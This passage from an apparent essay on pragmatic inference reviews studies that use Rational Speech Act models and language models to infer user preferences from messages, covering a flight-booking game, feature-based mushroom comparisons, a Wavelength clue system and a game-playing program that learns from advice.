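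Suppose a customer is equally likely to care about JetBlue or to like expensive flights, and the only JetBlue flight is also the only expensive one. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" both identify it, so a speaker who cares only about this booking uses each half the time. A speaker who is describing her preferences says "the JetBlue flight" 90% of the time if she cares about JetBlue and 10% if she doesn't. If α, the weight on the first kind of speaker, is 0.5, the customer says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.7 if she cares about JetBlue and 0.3 if she doesn't, so the listener should be 70% sure that she cares about JetBlue. If α is 1, the listener should stay at 50%.

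Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from 813 games. One player had a set of preferences about flights, and the other had to book flights that fit them from a new list each round. Guessing right without asking for another message earned more points, which gave the first player a reason to include information that would help in later rounds. The full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the messages only as descriptions of flights. The test used the 91 games in which players had communicated best, so the gain may be smaller with less careful users.

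The part of the model that describes preferences was a neural network trained on what players wrote. Lin and colleagues also tried a pragmatic version, in which the speaker considers what the listener will believe about her preferences and chooses the most informative way to express them, but this brought no improvement. The benefit came from recognising that people mention their preferences.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* draws a stronger conclusion from what people leave out. A user compares two mushrooms and explains which features decided her choice. If she mentions colour and shape but not weight, the method treats weight as irrelevant and adds a comparison with the mushrooms' weights swapped and her answer unchanged. Four unmentioned features can be swapped in 15 combinations, so one answer can produce 16 comparisons, including the original. The method can therefore learn from few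 user comparisons. In the paper's user study, the extra questions about features didn't significantly increase people's effort.

The inference from silence can go wrong here, as it did with the squeaking toy. Suppose she prefers one mushroom to another because it is 2 points better on colour and 1 point better on each of three other features. She may mention only colour, because it matters most. If the method then swaps the other three features between the mushrooms, the one she chose is 2 points better on colour but 3 points worse on the rest. She would now prefer the other mushroom, but the method would still record her original answer. It would be safer to swap one unmentioned feature at a time, or to ask her whether the others matter.

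### Language models as models of the speaker

The RSA model needs a list of everything the speaker might have said, which is infeasible to write out for ordinary language. A large language model can supply plausible alternatives or estimate how likely a person is to write a particular message.

Some researchers use RSA to help a machine choose what to say. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 system for the party game Wavelength, in which one player gives a clue to where a hidden target lies on a scale between two opposites. A language model proposes several clues, and separate calls to the model estimate how likely a listener would be to find the target from each one. The system then chooses a clue by the RSA rule. This significantly improved the play of a wide range of language models,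 including models that already reasoned step by step. These models evidently didn't do all of this reasoning unprompted, but the game doesn't test how well they infer what a user wants.

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, use a language model for the listener's side. Their program plays simple video games without knowing the rules or what counts as winning. It also gets one message of advice from an earlier player. If T is a theory of the game, E the program's experience and L the message, its belief is

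P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

To estimate P(L | T), the program gives a language model a description of the theory, asks it to write advice for a new player, and computes the probability that the model would write exactly the message received. If the model would write "avoid yellow at all cost!" once in 10,000 times when told that yellow objects are deadly, and once in a million times when told that they aren't, the message favours "deadly" by 100 to 1.

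Colas and colleagues tested people and the program on ten games. Each of the 120 participants played five of them, with no advice, advice from a person or advice from the program. Advice helped both people and the program learn faster by steering them away from dangerous objects and towards important discoveries. People and the program could also learn from each other's messages. The program also uses the language model to suggest rules that fit the advice, so its gains don't show how much the model of the speaker contributed.

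The researchers acknowledge that the language model isn't an accurate model of human speakers, but argue that only the relative probabilities under different theories matter. Those relative probabilities can also be wrong, however, and Bayes' rule depends entirely on them. If real players would write the message once in 10,000 times when yellow is deadly and once in 20,000 when it isn't, perhaps because many of them are wrong about the rules, the correct odds are 2 to 1, not 100 to 1. In a video game the program can recover by touching something yellow and seeing what happens, but an assistant that misreads a user's preferences can recover only if the user notices the mistake and corrects it.
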